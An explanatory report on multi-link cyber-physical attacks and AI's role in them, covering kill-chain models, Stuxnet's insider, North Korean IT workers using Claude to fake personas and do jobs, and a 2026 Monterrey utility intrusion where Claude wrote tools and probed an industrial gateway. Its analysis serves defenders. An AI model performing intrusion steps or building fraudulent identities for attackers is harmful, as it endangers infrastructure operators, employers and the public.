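# Cyber-physical attack chains in which AI supplies one link

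## What is a cyber-physical attack chain?

A cyber-physical attack involves both computer systems and physical things, such as equipment, buildings or industrial processes. An attack chain is a sequence of steps, or links, that must all succeed for the attack to reach its goal. A link can be digital (getting into a network), human (talking an employee into granting access) or physical (connecting a device on site). Someone who wants to disrupt a factory through its computers may need all three kinds. AI models can now do some of these steps or help people do them, and how much that changes an attack depends on the rest of the chain.

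Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or money. Its usual form is the phishing email, which imitates a trusted sender. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumping water or switching power. Office information technology (IT) handles email, files and payroll, and a fault there rarely breaks a machine.

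Uplift is the improvement AI gives an attacker over what they could do without it. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. A bottleneck is the link whose difficulty or cost most limits the attacker. To find bottlenecks, the researchers reviewed records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase. They concede that such estimates are subjective and vary with context.

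A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. In computer security, these tests run from factual quizzes up to the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model or person attempts a multi-step attack.

Many chains pass through an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access to the target. Insiders differ in why they help and in whether they know that they are helping:

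- A malicious insider acts on their own motives, such as a grudge or a political cause.
- A bribed insider does it for an outsider's money.
- A coerced insider gives in to threats or blackmail.
- A deceived insider does the attacker's work without knowing it.
- A planted insider obtained the access under a false identity to begin with, as North Korean IT workers have done in remote jobs at foreign companies.

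A person can fit more than one category, since a recruiter can pay someone and also lie to them about the task. A facilitator is someone outside the target who knowingly does part of the work, for instance by lending an identity or hosting equipment.

### How defenders describe an attack

Computer security took the word "chain" from the military. US targeting doctrine describes a "kill chain" of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) of the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted it into seven stages of network intrusion. In reconnaissance, the intruder researches and selects targets. In weaponization, they join malicious code to a carrier, such as a document. Delivery gets the carrier into the target's environment, and exploitation sets the code running by exploiting a software flaw or the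 user. Installation gives the intruder a lasting foothold. Command and control opens a channel back to the intruder, who then has hands-on access. The intruder does what they came for, usually copying data out, only in the seventh stage, actions on objectives.

Hutchins and colleagues call this a chain because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". Their example follows one group through three intrusion attempts over seven months. In the first, the group had a new exploit for a flaw that nobody had yet patched, but the attempt failed because the defenders blocked the delivery. They argue that even a major improvement at one stage is fruitless if the defenders can still stop the intruder at another. On the second attempt, the group changed its packaging and delivery and got past the defences that had worked before, so other measures had to stop it. The rule that every link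 must succeed applies only to a single attempt by a single route, because attackers can try again.

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers have done in real incidents. It sorts their behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is a goal, such as initial access (getting in) or exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a specific way to reach a goal, such as emailing a malicious attachment to a chosen person to gain initial access. The Lockheed Martin chain gives the order of events, and ATT&CK adds the detail. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers often use both in their threat models, which are structured accounts of who might attack, by what steps and with what harm.

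### From the network to the machinery

An intruder who has completed all seven stages of the Lockheed Martin chain in a utility's office network may still be far from affecting any pump or turbine. In *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, Assante and Lee (2015) judged that chain a good foundation but not a direct fit for attacks tailored to industrial systems, and they split the problem into two parts.

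Their Stage 1 looks much like the original chain. The attacker plans, prepares, breaks in, secures control of the foothold, and then explores and collects. This stage resembles an espionage operation, and often espionage is the whole purpose. In Stage 2, the attacker uses what they learned to develop and tune a capability that acts on the physical process, tests it on similar or identical equipment, and only then delivers and executes it.

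Skill at the first problem helps little with the second. Engineers design each control system for a particular process, so an attacker who wants a predictable physical effect has to understand that process, the design decisions behind it and the safety system that protects it. Validating the attack may require acquiring the actual industrial equipment, and a long time can pass between the two stages. The difficulty also depends on the attacker's aim. Assante and Lee consider it far easier to disrupt a control system than to manipulate a process deliberately. They also consider well-designed industrial networks easier to defend than office networks.

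An attacker may be able to skip Stage 1 if the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet, and an intruder who is only looking around can disable sensitive equipment by accident. Many campaigns, however, stop after Stage 1. The group behind Havex, malware that gathered data about industrial systems from thousands of sites over at least three years, used three different methods to break in, but nobody had documented a Stage 2 when Assante and Lee wrote.

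### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which long predates modern AI, is their example of a chain that ran through both stages. Researchers discovered this malware in 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. At a July 2025 congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2026), the journalist Kim Zetter called it the first known malicious code meant to cross from computers into the physical world and damage the equipment they control.

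Outsiders know the digital links best because researchers could analyse the code. The malware copied itself between machines, identified the specific industrial controllers it targeted, and interfered with them while showing the plant's operators false readings. It also spread far beyond Natanz but did no physical damage elsewhere.

The first and last links in the chain were physical. The Natanz network was reportedly air-gapped, or unconnected to outside networks. Ralph Langner, a control-system specialist, concluded in *To kill a centrifuge* that someone had to install the early version of Stuxnet by hand or carry it in. The last link was the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. What happened to them is less certain than the usual account suggests. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*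 that about 1,000 had broken, because Iran replaced that many in late 2009 or early 2010, and they thought Stuxnet could be the reason. Langner called the outcome unclear because the plant's problems could in theory have had another cause.

The human links were inside knowledge and access. Langner took the code's precision as a sign that somebody had supplied intimate knowledge of the plant. In 2015, Assante and Lee could say only that an insider might have carried the code in, "knowingly or unknowingly". Two later press investigations described such a person, but their accounts conflict.

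Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) reported in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who posed as a mechanic from a front company. In their account, the engineer supplied data that helped Stuxnet's developers and later got the malware into the Iranian nuclear facility, either directly or by infecting a colleague's system (summarised in Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility*).

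In January 2024 the newspaper de Volkskrant, where Modderkolk works, named Erik van Sabben as the person in that role. He was a Dutch engineer with business and family ties in Iran, whom the AIVD allegedly recruited in 2005. The newspaper spent two years on the story and spoke to dozens of people, 19 of them from the Dutch intelligence services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024).

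Much of this is still disputed. One source told de Volkskrant that the malware arrived on a water pump, but Langner replied that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA at the time, could not confirm the pump because the matter is still classified. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware...* collected these objections, noted earlier reports of a USB drive, and left open whether either method, or both, was used. The press summaries also differ on when van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident. SecurityWeek says it was two weeks after the attack, while DutchNews.nl says it was two years after the mission.

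Official sources have not settled whether the Netherlands was involved. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (2024), a set of written answers to the Dutch parliament, the interior minister cited a legal duty of secrecy and declined to comment on the country's "alleged" involvement. Wouter Scherpenisse, a researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, thinks nobody can say with certainty that the AIVD took an active part.

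It is also unclear what van Sabben knew. The family recalled signs of panic around the time of the attack, but this is weak evidence either way. The 2019 account describes a planted insider who understood the job, while the 2024 account may describe a recruited insider whose handlers deceived him about the cargo. A plant's security staff would need different defences against the two. Checking the front company might expose an impostor, but it would not expose a real engineer who has legitimate business on site and believes the errand is harmless.

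Hayden reportedly said Stuxnet cost one to two billion dollars to develop, but other security specialists doubt that figure. If Langner is right about the early version, the code was useless until somebody took it inside the facility. That link probably cost little compared with the engineering. Stuxnet is an extreme case, and a cruder attack may have fewer difficult links. Zetter told the congressional hearing that attackers do not need anything as precise as Stuxnet to disrupt or damage infrastructure.

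### Whole chain, many links, one link

AI can enter a chain like this in three ways, which call for different kinds of judgement.

An AI system can carry out the whole chain by itself. This is easiest to picture when every link is digital. If a link requires someone on site, the system would have to hire, persuade or deceive a person to do it, and the chain would no longer be entirely AI's work.

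AI can help at many links while a person stays in charge. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and list examples from every stage of the Lockheed Martin chain, from researching targets to sorting stolen documents.

AI can also supply just one link, while people do everything else by ordinary means. Developers' safety rules fit this case least well. The Frontier Model Forum finds that the rules mostly concern whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and whether it can run an attack from end to end by itself. Supplying one link can count as significant help, but only if someone can show that the link was the hard one.

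Whether a model's answer completes an attack chain depends on what the group using it can already do, and a tester rarely has that information. Suppose a chain consists of links A, B and C, and the model gives two groups the same answer, covering only B. The answer completes the chain for a group that can already manage A and C, but gives nothing usable to a group that can manage none of the three. A tester can't distinguish these cases by examining the answer alone.

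The missing part may also look innocent. The requests that Rodriguez and colleagues catalogue include company profiles, which turned out to be fake, and ideas for a publicity campaign with matching visuals. Both are routine work in a marketing department. Seeing more of the chain does not always help either. Zetter pointed out at the hearing that sabotage can be almost indistinguishable from espionage in its early stages, and that an intruder who came for information can later decide to cause damage.

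Not every small contribution is dangerous. Improving link B achieves nothing if the defenders reliably stop the attack at C, and how much it raises the odds of the whole attack depends on the odds at the other links. The uplift also depends on the attacker's alternatives. If the group could have hired someone to do B, or done it by hand in a few more weeks, the model saved it some time and money, and the uplift was small even though the attack used the model.

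## How have AI deception, human helpers and equipment been combined?

The best-documented chain that joins AI, human helpers and equipment is a payroll fraud in which North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), the workers number in the thousands and the North Korean government takes an estimated 85 to 90% of their revenue. The US Treasury put that revenue at nearly $800 million for 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*.

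Each of these workers is a planted insider. The equipment is ordinary office laptops, and the known damage is lost money and data, not physical destruction. The scheme is still the best case to study because different outsiders have seen different links of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw what workers asked its AI to do. A security firm saw inside a house full of company laptops, and US prosecutors have followed the American helpers. They mostly observed different workers, so the account below combines separate cases.

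### The North Korean scheme, link by link

A worker first needs an identity that an employer can check. Some workers steal a real person's identity, and the Justice Department (2026) alleges that some have used fabricated identity documents. The FBI has seen others rent Americans' social media and professional networking accounts that have years of genuine activity. Several governments warned in the *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) that third parties also supply images of their own identity documents.

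Workers used Claude to fill in the rest of the persona, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). It helped them write professional backgrounds, build project portfolios, tie these into a plausible career and look up cultural references. Before that, somebody with good English presumably had to write it all. When a worker stole or rented an identity, the name and any older account still came from a real person.

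Workers use AI, hired people or both for the interview. About 10% of the activity Anthropic saw was interview preparation, such as mock interviews and rehearsed answers. Workers also used Claude during coding tests.

One candidate seems to have relied on AI during the interview itself. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an application in June 2025 to Nisos, a risk-intelligence firm that tracks this kind of fraud. The résumé of the supposed Florida-based AI architect matched the job advertisement almost word for word. On the video call, the candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. That is a reasonable guess, but reading notes from a colleague would produce the same eye movements. The interviewers then asked about a hurricane they had made up, and the candidate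 calmly reported minor rain and wind. The attack would have ended there, but Nisos continued the hiring process to see where the work laptop went.

Hired people can do the same job as the AI tool. The FBI reports that workers pay Americans to appear on camera or take part in interviews, and pay freelancers from South Asia or West Africa to sit interviews for them. Workers also pay people to take the drug tests or give the fingerprints that some employers require, which a language model cannot do.

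Most of the Claude use took place in the next stage, the daily work. Anthropic judged about 80% of the use consistent with active employment. By task, 61% was front-end development (the part of a website that users see), 26% was general programming and scripting, and 3% was back-end development. The deception at this stage consists largely of handing in acceptable code and writing normal messages to colleagues. Fake faces may also matter, but Anthropic would not have seen them because people make them with other companies' software.

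According to Anthropic, AI replaced years of training for North Korean workers. The regime used to prepare them at elite institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, so it could deploy only as many as it could train. The operators Anthropic observed "appear unable to perform basic technical tasks" or communicate professionally without AI, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. As examples, Anthropic gives simulated prompts based on real ones, including questions about how to use Outlook and what an emoticon means.

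I would not expect a trained engineer to ask those questions, but no one has evidence for this. Anthropic can observe only what people typed, so it has to infer what they could have done alone.

Skilled programmers also rely on AI for routine work, and a database specialist may know little about websites. The governments behind the July 2026 alert agree that the workers use AI to hide their identities and expand their activities, but say that they "often possess high-level skills". Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, mentions employers who were surprised to learn that some of their best new recruits were impostors.

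Both descriptions can be true of a workforce of thousands, since Anthropic would most easily notice the people who depend most on Claude. Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that AI has "effectively removed" the training constraint, but it doesn't give the counts of workers before and after they had AI that would be needed to test this.

The FBI has also found workers who get a job and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, a fraction of the salary to do the work. The workers would have little reason to hire anyone if AI could do the whole job cheaply. They may hold more jobs than they can manage even with AI, or some tasks may still need a competent person.

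The next link is physical. An employer that thinks it has hired someone in Ohio will send the laptop to Ohio, and somebody there has to receive it and keep it online. Facilitators do this at home, in what investigators call laptop farms, so the worker doesn't have to be in the country. When Nisos sent its candidate a specially prepared laptop, the camera showed a closet stacked with machines. Roughly 40 devices were on the network, about half of them in active use, and willing Americans were hosting them. Nobody has documented AI doing any of this work.

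Payment, the last link, also relies on people. The worker gives the employer a third party's bank account, and the third party forwards the money and keeps a fee, according to the governments' alert. Nisos found that wages also pass through American accounts opened under stolen identities. Anthropic writes of AI assistance "at every stage", but in discussing revenue it describes no task that Claude performed in moving the money. It argues there that AI probably lets each operator hold several jobs at once.

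### What prosecutors allege and what courts have settled

On 13 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests, searches of more than 40 homes and the seizure of about 187 devices. These figures, and the more than 70 affected companies in the headline, come from two sets of events.

The 14 defendants and the 70 companies are from an indictment in Ohio. The defendants are two US citizens, ten people based in China and two people whose names remain under seal. Prosecutors allege that North Korean workers and their helpers obtained remote jobs from 2019 to about July 2025 and brought in roughly $3 million. The homes and devices were involved in an FBI operation in Texas in late September. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Justice Department did not respond when asked whether the indictment and the operation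 were connected.

The 187 devices therefore can't be assumed to belong to the 70 companies. An FBI official in Dallas said that each seized laptop "potentially represents one company" with a North Korean worker, according to the Justice Department's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026). At best, that makes 187 an upper limit on the number of companies, because the total includes both laptops and devices for controlling computers.

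The helpers in the Ohio case allegedly divided the work. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reports that one American, whom prosecutors call a co-conspirator but have not charged, allegedly kept about two dozen company laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts under false names. One of the two arrested men allegedly lent his name and a fraudulent driver's licence to help a worker get hired. The other allegedly hosted laptops at home under various names and received about $190,000 from five employers. No court has yet tested these accusations.

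Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* lists conduct covered by guilty pleas in earlier cases, including selling stolen identities to overseas workers, hosting company laptops and evading employers' vetting, including drug tests. Seol (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that a Maryland man received a 15-month sentence for helping a North Korean in China work on software for the US Federal Aviation Administration. That conviction establishes that the scheme reached a government contract, but not that anyone attempted to interfere with aviation.

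The Justice Department's summary of the Ohio indictment does not mention AI. It attributes the scheme to false documents, tools that disguised the workers' location, and facilitators. The FBI likewise explains the scheme's recent evolution by the growing use of hired people. These omissions are weak evidence that AI played no part, because prosecutors can prove wire fraud without showing who or what wrote the code. The dates are better evidence that the chain worked before AI was added. The alleged scheme began in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic notes that the wider operation predates language models.

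### What insiders and devices achieve without AI

Several other cases have no known AI role, and they show how much a bribe or a few minutes inside a building can contribute.

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff outside the United States to copy customer records. The staff had legitimate access to those records, so the criminals did not need to break in. But the staff could not hand over passwords or customers' funds, so to steal money the criminals still had to pose as Coinbase and deceive customers one by one. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay. Coinbase estimated the cost of the incident at $180 million to $400 million.

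 That estimate covered repairs to its systems and repayments to deceived customers.

The security firm Group-IB found that, in one bank heist, a criminal group known as UNC2891 had physically installed a small computer inside the bank's internal network. The computer had its own mobile connection, which let the group bypass the bank's outer defences. According to press reports, the heist failed, and it was unclear whether the group had sent one of its own people or bribed an employee.

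The group also needed people to withdraw the money. In its wider campaign against two Indonesian banks, it recruited money mules (people who collect or move stolen money), made cloned cards and coordinated withdrawals from cash machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UNC2891 Money Mule Network Reveals Full Scope of ATM Fraud Operation*.

Planted devices are not new either. *Banks Attacked through Malicious Hardware Connected to the Local Network* (Schneier, 2018) reproduced an account of attacks in which criminals left inexpensive, widely available hardware on bank premises. The devices were small and looked ordinary, which made the entry point harder to find. Access to the building was harder to obtain than the hardware.

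Attackers can deceive people convincingly on video without AI. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes hackers who impersonate people on video calls by playing genuine recordings of earlier victims, not AI-generated faces. The FBI attributes more than $400 million in stolen cryptocurrency over 18 months to this scheme. An evaluator measuring the uplift from a face-generating model would have to compare it with methods like this one, not with having no way to fake a call.

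### How often insiders are involved

Verizon's 2026 study covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches and attributes 12% of them to internal actors. That figure includes honest mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person.

Deliberate misuse of access accounts for 766 breaches, just under 4% of the total. The most common motive is convenience, at 60%. Verizon's example is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Money is the motive in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. If those shares hold for all 766, insiders who meant to profit or do harm account for between 1 and 2% of all breaches.

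The share of misuse has fallen from a peak of nearly 8% in the 2024 edition. Verizon attributes some of the decline to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they detect malicious insiders, so the decline is weak evidence that such insiders have become rarer.

These figures don't match the five types of insider well. Verizon recorded more than one category of actor in only about 1% of misuse breaches, which suggests that few known cases involve an insider and an outsider working together, though both parties to a bribe try to hide it. Cases in which an outsider deceives an employee usually fall under social engineering, which played a part in 21% of breaches. Verizon has only an indirect measure of coercion. One contributor found that about 1 in 500 employees had accessed highly compromising material on a work computer. Someone could blackmail these employees, but nobody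 knows how many have been blackmailed.

Verizon estimates the number of North Korean workers separately. It counts about 15,000 possibly stolen identities and assumes that a typical worker uses three to five at a time, which gives 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Verizon puts the total in the "low thousands" and stresses the uncertainty. It found that most of the activity was aimed at collecting salaries, and it could not substantiate suggestions that the workers give other state hackers access.

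The breach figures also leave out some physical attacks, because they include only incidents in which data got out. An insider who damaged a machine without exposing any data would not appear in them.

### Does AI make planted insiders cheap?

Some in the security industry now use the term "synthetic insider" for a fraudulent employee whose face, voice and CV are partly AI-generated. The Next Web's *The 'synthetic insider'* argues that AI has made all three cheap to fake, and that attackers can now fake live video as well as photographs. The article's clearest example is the North Korean scheme.

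Anthropic's findings support a version of this view in which competence is the ingredient that is easy to obtain. If people with little training can hold engineering jobs, more people could become insiders. TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes* reports that the workers now also seek positions in health care, sales and marketing, using AI tools among other methods. Much of the work in sales and marketing is writing, which language models do well.

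The income figures are consistent with one person holding several jobs. Dividing the Treasury's $800 million by Verizon's 3,000 to 5,000 workers gives about $160,000 to $270,000 per worker, which is probably more than one ordinary programming job would pay. But both figures are rough estimates for different years, and the calculation doesn't measure how much of the income depends on AI.

The opposing view is that people and places still limit the scale. AI makes it easier to apply for jobs, but each new job still needs an identity that passes the checks, a home address for the laptop and an account for the wages. In the Ohio case, $3 million from 70 employers is about $43,000 per employer, or a few months' pay for an American programmer. The Next Web describes an earlier set of cases that brought in more than $5 million from over 100 companies, or about $50,000 each. If those averages are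 typical, jobs end quickly or pay little, and the scheme has to keep finding new ones.

Law enforcement has made the houses harder to use. The FBI says the workers now spread their laptops over more farms, with fewer machines in each, so that they lose fewer in a single raid. The seizures fit that pattern. According to HR Dive, agents took more than 70 devices from eight locations in October 2024, or about nine per location. The Texas searches yielded fewer than five per home. Smaller farms require more facilitators for the same number of jobs, and each additional facilitator might talk, get caught or ask for more money.

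Relying on human helpers makes the scheme more expensive and riskier, but it has not yet capped the scheme's size, and the helpers do not seem to be running out so far. The workers look for Americans in financial difficulty, and some of the tasks they offer sound like harmless odd jobs. Otto reports that CrowdStrike, a security company that worked with the FBI on the Texas operation, expects the takedown of a laptop farm to have only a limited and mostly local effect.

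The two views mostly concern different links. AI has probably made lack of skill less of an obstacle, while identity, hosting and payment remain obstacles. The FBI attributes the growing use of facilitators to better detection by employers, pressure from law enforcement and the wish to hold more jobs at once. Only the last of these has an obvious connection to AI, so the growth is weak evidence that AI has shifted the main constraint from training to facilitators.

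None of this makes it easy to place someone inside a factory or power station. A remote job gives the attacker an account on the employer's network, and perhaps sensitive data, but not physical access to the machinery. Hired helpers can in principle provide that access. Greig reports that, according to the FBI, North Korean workers have already paid people to go to companies in person and intimidate them. AI can't do that task, and the helper runs most of the risk.

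As of December 2026, no known public case combines AI deception, a physical tool and a human insider in an attack that caused physical damage. Stuxnet reportedly used the tool and the insider but came before modern AI. The North Korean scheme uses AI, insiders and equipment, but mainly to collect wages. There could be a case that isn't public, since governments classify sabotage investigations and an AI-written message may leave no sign of its origin. For now, analysts can assess the full combination only from links that investigators have documented separately.

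## What has AI contributed to attacks on industrial systems?

In January 2026 an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to work through the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and then tried and failed to reach its operational technology. The fullest account is Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. Dragos sells security software and services to industrial companies, so it gains when those companies take such attacks seriously.

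### The Monterrey intrusion

The utility was one target in a larger campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government data and civilian records. Another firm, Gambit Security, recovered a large amount of material from the campaign and asked Dragos to help with the part about the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. These files are more direct evidence of AI's role than Nisos had in its hiring case.

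The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them based on what had worked, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data that came back and write it up in Spanish. A person still set the tasks, but Dragos calls Claude the "primary technical executor". The techniques were well known and publicly documented.

Dragos found no sign that the attacker had set out to reach industrial equipment or knew much about it. The attacker asked Claude to survey the office network, and Claude found a server hosting an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant's equipment and the office systems. Although nobody had given it any industrial context, Claude worked out what the gateway was for, rated it an important target and looked for a way in. Its attempts to log in all failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the operational technology was breached.

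Dragos also writes that AI helped the attacker develop a "viable access pathway" to the industrial side. "Viable" is too strong, because the route ended at a login page. The attacker never got far enough to show whether they could have affected a pump, and they had not begun the second stage of Assante and Lee's two-stage chain.

The claim that AI made the attack faster is easier to believe. Dragos estimates that AI cut tool development from days or weeks to hours, and that Claude identified the gateway within hours of the attacker gaining access to the office network. The comparison is with the time such work usually takes people, because nobody can observe the same attacker working without AI. An experienced intruder might also have noticed the gateway, since intruders normally look for valuable servers, but this attacker had no apparent knowledge of industrial systems and could easily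 have missed it.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

In August 2026, US agencies reported that AI had been used at a different link in the attack chain, to write tools that communicate directly with programmable logic controllers (PLCs). These are small, rugged industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment such as pumps and valves. The warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A, 2026), came from the NSA, the FBI, the Department of Energy, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and the Environmental Protection Agency, which leads federal work on the security of water utilities.

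The agencies observed unnamed actors searching for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States and using AI-generated scripts against them. The scripts used public information about known flaws and imitated ordinary monitoring software. Most of the targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings. The agencies judged that the actors were probably exploring these sites, refining their tools on particular controller models and preparing to disrupt operations later.

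The agencies warned that unauthorised access could halt processes, damage equipment, cause injuries if someone interfered with safety systems, and trigger failures that spread to connected facilities, but they reported no physical effect from the activity. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University likewise summarised the activity as reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks".

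It is less clear how far the actors went inside the controllers. The agencies say the actors were reading and changing stored data, but also describe them as preparing to make changes. The actors may have made small changes as tests, which would be one link further along the attack chain than reading data, but still short of disrupting a plant.

The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools of this kind. They give no measurement of the reduction and don't explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated, though they may have good reasons for both claims that they can't publish. Outsiders can treat AI's presence as well attested because five agencies vouch for it, but they can't check how much expertise or time it saved.

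### The 2026 attacks on US water systems

The attacks that did interrupt American water services in 2026 used a simpler method, and investigators have not shown that AI played any part in them. On 30 July the FBI and EPA announced in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. The attackers had reached internet-connected controllers and changed their settings, which left operators unable to monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost water pressure, and there was flooding. On the same day CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

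CISA later counted more than 100 exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Many of those systems may never have lost service. CISA also said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which seems slightly inconsistent with the floods and boil-water notices, unless "significant" refers to the scale of the harm.

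Neither July announcement mentions AI, and the attackers had little need of it. The targets appear to have been the easiest available, such as devices that anyone could reach over the internet and that still had their factory passwords (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. Hackers linked to Iran had attacked industrial devices at a Pennsylvania water facility in 2023. Earlier in 2026, the EPA had publicised attacks in which Iran-affiliated hackers wiped devices' settings and tampered with sensors, causing disruption and financial loss.

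The link to AI comes mainly from press coverage that puts the July attacks next to the August warning. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) says the device in that warning had played a key role in the water attacks. But the warning concerned Siemens controllers, and by 30 July the FBI had seen the water attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation. The five agencies say the targeting extends beyond Siemens, so the same people could be behind both, but that would not show that they used AI in July.

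Axios also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days. A specialist at Nozomi Networks, another industrial security company, had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. The type of plant and the devices involved are unknown, and Axios does not attribute any part of the break-in to AI.

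Texas comes up often in this coverage, but the reports concern several different things:

- In January 2024, well before the current wave, hackers targeted the water systems of small Texas towns. The Star's *Tiny Texas city repels Russia-tied hackers eyeing water system* (2024) describes a city manager who rushed to unplug the computer that ran the city's water after learning of the attacks.
- In August 2026 the federal government began a six-month trial of cybersecurity and AI tools to protect Texas water systems, as described by Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*. The AI in this case belongs to the defenders.
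- In December 2026 an attack took down the website and phone lines of the state's environmental agency. The agency investigates water quality but does not supply water, and the account by Greig (2026), in *Texas investigating cyberattack on state environmental agency*, gives no role to AI.

Texas is also not among the six states that SecureWorld names as targets of the July campaign, though CISA has not released the full list.

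On 1 December 2026, CISA said it was responding to "numerous incidents" involving AI-backed tools at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations, Greig reports. The agency did not say how many. The incidents did not necessarily involve machinery, since water and power companies also have email, billing and personnel systems.

### Why access to a controller is not yet harm

In Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, a water operator found one Monday in July that a pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Crews took the plant offline, and the city asked residents to use less water. According to McLaughlin, workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* gives the restart time as 90 minutes, after staff isolated the affected system and restored a backup. Residents never lost their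 supply, because the city's water tower usually holds enough for two days.

The attackers had therefore completed every digital link in the chain and stopped a pump, but taps kept running because the tower supplied the missing water and kept the pipes under pressure. If pressure is lost, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities tell people to boil their water as a precaution. SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* describes Minnesota's safety margin as narrow and dependent on stored water, quick operators and the ability to switch to manual procedures.

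The FBI and EPA found that the damage elsewhere depended partly on whether a controller operated machinery or only monitored it, what that machinery did, and whether staff could run it by hand. In Plymouth, also in Minnesota, officials found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. They disconnected the devices and ran the sites manually until they had dealt with the breach.

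One obstacle to deliberate harm is that attackers need the process knowledge Assante and Lee describe. A number stored in a controller might be a pressure limit or a counter that no longer matters, and an attacker can't find out from the manufacturer's manual which it is at a given plant. Attackers need almost none of this knowledge to lock the operators out, as the July attackers did.

Safety systems are a further obstacle to attackers. They are meant to shut a process down or hold it within limits when the ordinary controls fail, whatever the cause, so an attacker may force a shutdown without causing damage. However, attackers can also target the safety systems themselves. The Siemens models on the agencies' list include controllers designed for safety functions, and the agencies name interference with emergency shutdowns among the possible consequences.

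Manual operation and recovery limit how long an attack's effects last. They require enough staff who know how to run the plant by hand, and backups that the attacker has not altered. A utility that can run without its controllers for a few days has time to repair them, but it may not have that time if its staff are out of practice at manual work. The FBI and EPA therefore recommend that utilities practise manual operation.

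The Ukrainian power outage of December 2015 shows the physical effect a cyber-physical attack chain can have. McLaughlin treats it as the start of a series of Russian cyberattacks on the country's grid. Published accounts generally say that about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies lost power for between one and six hours. Staff restored the supply by switching equipment back on by hand, but the companies' control systems took much longer to repair. The attackers spent months preparing, years before language models could have helped them.

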